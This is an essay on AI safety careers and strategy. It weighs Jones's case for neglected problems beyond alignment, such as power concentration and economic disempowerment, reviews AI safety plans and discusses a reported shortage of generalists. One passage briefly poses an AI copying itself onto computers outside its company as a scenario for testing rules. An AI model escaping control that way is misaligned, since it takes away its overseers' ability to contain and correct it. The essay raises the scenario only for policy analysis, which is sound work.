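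Bengio's objection is partly persuasive when applied to work like Jones's, because a system that trains a model to do alignment research can also train it to do almost anything else. The objection is weaker if the companies would build the same models anyway, because then it matters a good deal who decides what the models are good at. It is also unclear whether departures would slow anyone down, since a company can replace people who leave with people who worry less. Neither man is a neutral judge, since Jones works for Anthropic and Bengio was recruiting for LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build safer AI.

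Experienced people have moved both into and out of AI companies. Joe Carlsmith announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he was joining the company to help design Claude's character. Benton (2026) explained in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that he was moving to METR, an independent group that evaluates the safety of AI companies' systems, because competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety.

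Someone who has just finished a course is deciding whether to join, which is easier than deciding whether to leave. Bengio's account of his own reasoning suggests that those who do join should write down what would make them quit before they have a salary or colleagues to lose.

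## Where Jones thinks more people are needed

People who advise newcomers often say that AI safety has a talent gap, meaning too few capable people for some kind of work. They may mean that a problem is important, that few people work on it, or that employers cannot fill their vacancies. A newcomer who mistakes either of the first two claims for the third could spend a year preparing for a job that doesn't exist.

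An economist might want to study how ordinary people could keep some bargaining power once AI produces most of the world's wealth. The problem is important if AI could plausibly replace most workers and governments would then have less reason to look after them. Few people work on it if a search turns up only a handful of essays. Even if both are true, she may not find anyone to pay her. To find out, she would have to look for advertised posts and ask employers how many suitable applicants they get. If there are no posts, she would need a grant, a university job or her own organisation. She should also ask whether people avoid the problem because nobody can see how to make progress on it.

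### What would remain after alignment

Jones made the case for topics like hers in January 2025, in *Alignment is not all you need*. He assumed that developers might, within a few years, build AI that could do what most remote workers do, and told readers who disagreed that the article probably wasn't for them. People in AI safety commonly sort the risks into malfunctions, misuse and loss of control, and treat loss of control as the hard one. Jones thought this left out three problems that would remain even if people solved alignment. He discussed them in order, each time assuming that people had solved the one before.

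He began with coordination. Developers gain a lot by being first, so they have a strong reason to rush. A company that knows how to align its system may still do it badly, and one that slows down to do it properly may lose to a less careful rival. Rules in one country can't fix this because companies in several countries build leading models. An international agreement might, but Jones expected it to be slow and hard to enforce, since anyone who broke it would gain a lot.

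Jones thought that even if every developer deployed only aligned AI, whoever built it first could end up permanently in charge, with better weapons and a stronger economy than anyone else. Regulators would struggle to enforce a law against someone so far ahead. He did not think giving everyone the model would solve this, because the winner would have to be willing to share it, the advantage would pass to whoever had the most chips to run it on, and terrorists would get it too.

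Even if the winner doesn't want to dominate anyone, people would lose the power that comes from being needed at work. Jones often heard universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) proposed as the answer, but he asked why a government would keep paying people who gave it nothing in return. Countries that depend on oil or minerals tend to develop poor institutions and high inequality, and his colleague Luke Drago called the AI version of this the "intelligence curse". A basic income in one rich country might also do nothing for people elsewhere.

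Jones rejected the usual reassurance that new technology creates new jobs. He thought AI might take the new jobs too, and that the change might happen in perhaps 3 years, compared with about 60 for the industrial revolution. He expected human art and handmade goods to support very few people. Manual work might last a little longer, but wages would crash once everyone who had lost a desk job competed for it.

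The claim about lost leverage is the easiest to dispute. Pensioners in rich democracies mostly don't work, yet governments spend a great deal on them, partly because they vote. Jones could reply that working people pay for those pensions, and that voting rights may not last once governments no longer need workers. Nobody knows which view is right, so economists have good reason to study the question.

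One commenter disputed all three problems. He argued that a developer would apply a working alignment method because it would die along with everyone else if it didn't. He didn't think concentrated power was necessarily a problem, since he would rather trust the winner of the race than many owners, any one of whom might want revenge on the world. He also argued that an AI that shares human values would run the economy for people's benefit whether or not they had any power over it.

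Jones agreed that several powerful rivals with advanced AI would be dangerous, but thought people could act now to make it more likely that the winner would serve everyone. He also said the commenter defined alignment more broadly than he did. He agreed that an AI acting in the interests of all humanity would probably solve the problems of power and economics, though coordination would then be harder. But he said an AI that only does what its creators intend could make them rich and leave everyone else powerless. The commenter accepted that he had used "alignment" in two senses, and concluded that the economic problem then comes down to making sure whoever wins the race acts in everyone's interest.

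The distinction answers the commenter's point about economics but not the one about self-interest, because a developer that loses control of its AI suffers too, even on Jones's definition. A better answer to the second point is that a race can make the risk look worth taking. A company that puts the chance of losing control at 5% and expects a reckless rival to win if it waits six months may go ahead even though it fully understands the danger.

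Jones's argument therefore supports the claim that these problems are important, at least for readers who accept his assumption about human-level AI. He said people often overlook them but gave no figures. He thought one reason might be that AI companies and governments find it awkward to write about risks in which they are the villains. The only employer he mentioned was BlueDot, which was advertising for a strategist.

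He wrote more about neglect in *AI safety content you could create*, also from January 2025. Few people seemed to be working on these problems, and he offered four possible reasons:

- the AI safety community had little understanding of them;
- its members had the wrong skills and experience;
- so few people had started that there was no obvious way in;
- there were no organisations for people to join.

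The lack of organisations matters most for the economist. It would leave the problem neglected and mean that no jobs were advertised, so she could not tell from job boards that she was needed.

Jones wanted economists, political scientists and military strategists to look at these problems because he suspected they would quickly see things the field had missed. He was keener to publicise the coordination and economics problems than the power problem, because hearing that the first to build advanced AI could dominate the world might encourage people to race to build it.

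The problems have since become better known. 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk*, a careers guide updated in September 2026, lists extreme power concentration as a core problem. It lists gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence bit by bit as AI takes over their roles, as an emerging priority. These listings don't show how many people work on either problem, but newcomers may want to check whether Jones is still right that "few people" do.

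### Missing explanations, rules and tests

Jones's strongest evidence is for the need for explanatory writing, because part of his job was finding readings for the courses. He kept coming across terms that people in the field used freely but nobody had explained well anywhere easy to find. One was the "critical period", the time after AI reaches roughly human level, when decisions have extremely high stakes for the future. Another was "scaffolding", the software around a model that lets it use tools, break a task into parts and prompt copies of itself. He thought writing definitions mattered slightly less than filling the other gaps but might suit a beginner who wanted a low-stakes start.

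He also wanted short case studies on why countries with nuclear weapons didn't immediately use them to dominate their rivals, how governments agreed not to clone humans, and why the world dealt with CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, so much faster than with climate change. He found many existing accounts too long, too academic and hard to trust, and they didn't explain how the lessons might apply to AI.

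Norway would be a good case for the economist to study. People describing its success usually say that it taxed its oil, invested the money and promoted education, but Jones wanted to know what had given its leaders a reason to do this. He also noted that the comparison might fail because educated Norwegians could still earn their country more money by working, which may not be true of anyone once AI does the work.

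BlueDot still wants more people to explain AI safety. In *AI safety comms work that I would be excited to see*, Ang (2026) suggested small grants for new creators and much larger ones to support an excellent creator for years.

In BlueDot Impact's list of project ideas from early 2024, Jones also thought people had done less analysis of which rules would reduce the risk of losing control of AI than of rules against misuse. He saw few careful critiques explaining why technical governance measures might fail. A participant could choose one danger, write out step by step how it might happen, and check which rules would interrupt it. For example, if an AI copied itself onto computers outside the company, a duty to report incidents would help only after the escape, while a security standard might prevent it.

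Filling the other gap, the shortage of model testing in languages other than English, depends more on who is available. A nurse who speaks Swahili may notice dangerous medical advice in Swahili that a much better programmer would miss. Jones gave no figures for either gap and did not suggest that employers were hiring to fill them.

### A plan for the field, and who should write it

The largest gap on Jones's list was a plan for making very capable AI go well. In a work test for the strategist job, with Jones as the contact, BlueDot Impact admitted that neither it nor the field had a solid one. Without one, BlueDot found it hard to tell participants whether mechanistic interpretability would make AI safe, or how much developing countries matter for reducing catastrophic risk. BlueDot intended to start from scenarios where AI does harm, look at possible measures against each, and choose a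 small set that would deal with all the major risks. It had also considered starting from what people want to protect. BlueDot's *How to construct a good AI safety plan* lists one option as taking something like the EU's fundamental rights and asking how AI would affect each.

Jones spent over 100 hours on the question in January 2025. He read more than 50 plans and interviewed at least ten researchers. Many plans stopped or became vague once they had dealt with misalignment, and others didn't explain how to bring about the things they called for, such as a pause. In *Key paths, plans and strategies to AI safety success*, which BlueDot Impact published and he updated in June 2025, he sorted the proposals into a few main routes:

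- build advanced AI first through an international coalition, on the model of the physics laboratory CERN;
- agree not to build the most dangerous systems, with inspections like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency;
- limit rivals' AI projects through threats or sabotage;
- help a careful company or government win the race, often in the hope that its AI can then align more powerful systems;
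- build stronger defences and institutions so that society can withstand powerful AI;
- do many useful things at once and hope they add up to enough.

Jones favoured a combination of approaches, partly because it would use more kinds of people. Technical researchers could help the careful developers, political experts could work on agreements and deterrence, and entrepreneurs could build the defences. This is useful for someone choosing a direction, but it is not the small set of measures BlueDot set out to find.

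Jones's complaint that the field lacks a plan is in some tension with his rule that newcomers should prefer action to strategy. Experience is the natural explanation, since Jones had spent two and a half years in the field when he did his review, while a newcomer with 20 hours would probably reinvent one of the 50 plans.

But experience only partly resolves the tension. Jones was dissatisfied with the plans on his list even though very experienced people had written some of them, including Holden Karnofsky and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. He also guessed that anyone who understood his list of routes would be in the top tenth of the AI safety community on strategy. If he was right, a newcomer could catch up with most of the field in a few weeks of reading.

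Limiting the size of the question probably makes more sense than keeping newcomers away from strategy. Jones thought it would be really valuable to improve an existing plan, not just criticise it. Someone who has worked in arms control could write about how inspectors get access to a site and what that implies for data centres, without proposing a plan for the whole world. A good plan should make such openings easy to find, and one test in BlueDot Impact's *What makes a good AI safety plan* is whether newcomers could quickly understand their potential role.

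### The shortage of generalists

In 2026 the debate turned to generalists, the people who run programmes, operations or organisations rather than doing research. In April, Kairos, which runs talent programmes for AI safety, argued in *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists* that they had become the hardest people to hire. It drew on its own hiring and on conversations with about 30 senior leaders. Research posts often attracted dozens of qualified applicants. Other posts could attract hundreds of applications, but no more than five from people with the ability, commitment and knowledge of AI safety that the employer wanted. About 20 research fellowships expected to train 2,000 to 2,500 people that year, while seven programmes for other kinds of work would train about 300.

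Jones had offered no comparable evidence about vacancies for the problems he named. But Kairos did not identify the employers or give figures for individual hiring rounds, and it advertised a residency for generalists in the same post. The fellowship numbers are also weaker evidence than they look, since a field may need fewer managers than researchers. Kairos claimed only that generalists are harder to find than researchers, not that they do more good.

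BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety Needs Generalists*, an advert for an online event, repeated the diagnosis and warned that the bar was high and the way in was largely informal. BlueDot also makes a wider case for talent work, which means finding and training other people. Its *Startup studio* estimated that about 2,000 people work full-time on AI safety and that the field needs 100,000 by 2030. Chris Strahle titled his October 2026 post for BlueDot *If you are awesome at technical work, do talent*.

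The usual argument for this is that a researcher who recruits two equally good people adds more than she would by doing the research herself. That holds only if the recruits find useful work, and Kairos already saw smaller returns from additional researchers outside the top 10%. BlueDot and its funder, Coefficient Giving, also have an obvious interest in the conclusion. A Coefficient Giving staff member made a similar argument in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*.

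Applicants can still struggle to find paid work despite the shortage. In *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, Marais (2026) described treating her paid web design work like a side project for six months. She volunteered for two AI safety organisations, redesigning a website for one and an events page for the other. She also took advice from two careers services and completed a short BlueDot course. She had some promising leads but no contracted work.

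People kept advising her to write publicly, but she doubted this was a good use of most people's time. Ben West, who was trying to hire generalists, shared her doubts. He thought applicants should show they had succeeded at the work they wanted to be hired for, which usually isn't writing. So Jones's advice to publish makes more sense for researchers and policy people than for event organisers.

Another commenter objected that if demand were so high, nobody would need to do months of unpaid work to get a job. He thought the field should say it lacks "highly skilled generalists". This is probably the best way to reconcile the two accounts, since Kairos had itself reported hundreds of applications. Employers have plenty of applicants but too few they are willing to hire.

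Some of the confusion comes from the word "generalist". Marais used it for any specialist outside research and policy, while Kairos mainly wanted programme managers, chiefs of staff and founders. Ang (2026), in *What even is a generalist?*, also questioned the term, though she agreed that the field needs a greater range of talent. But the definition can't explain all of the confusion, because a commenter who wanted an operations job had also been searching for more than six months. Employers want more knowledge of the field than a BlueDot course provides, and Kairos acknowledged that junior people have almost nowhere to prove themselves. Its residency has begun to help, with 27 people in the first cohort, according to *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer*.

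Jones and Kairos agree that the field lacks organisations and ways in, but Jones asked which problems deserved more attention, while Kairos asked which jobs stayed empty. BlueDot Impact's current advice, in *About this blog*, is closer to Jones's approach. It tells newcomers to start from a problem they want to solve rather than from the jobs that are open. This suits the economist if she can find funding. A capable organiser who needs a salary should start with the vacancies, and might found the institute that the economist can't find.
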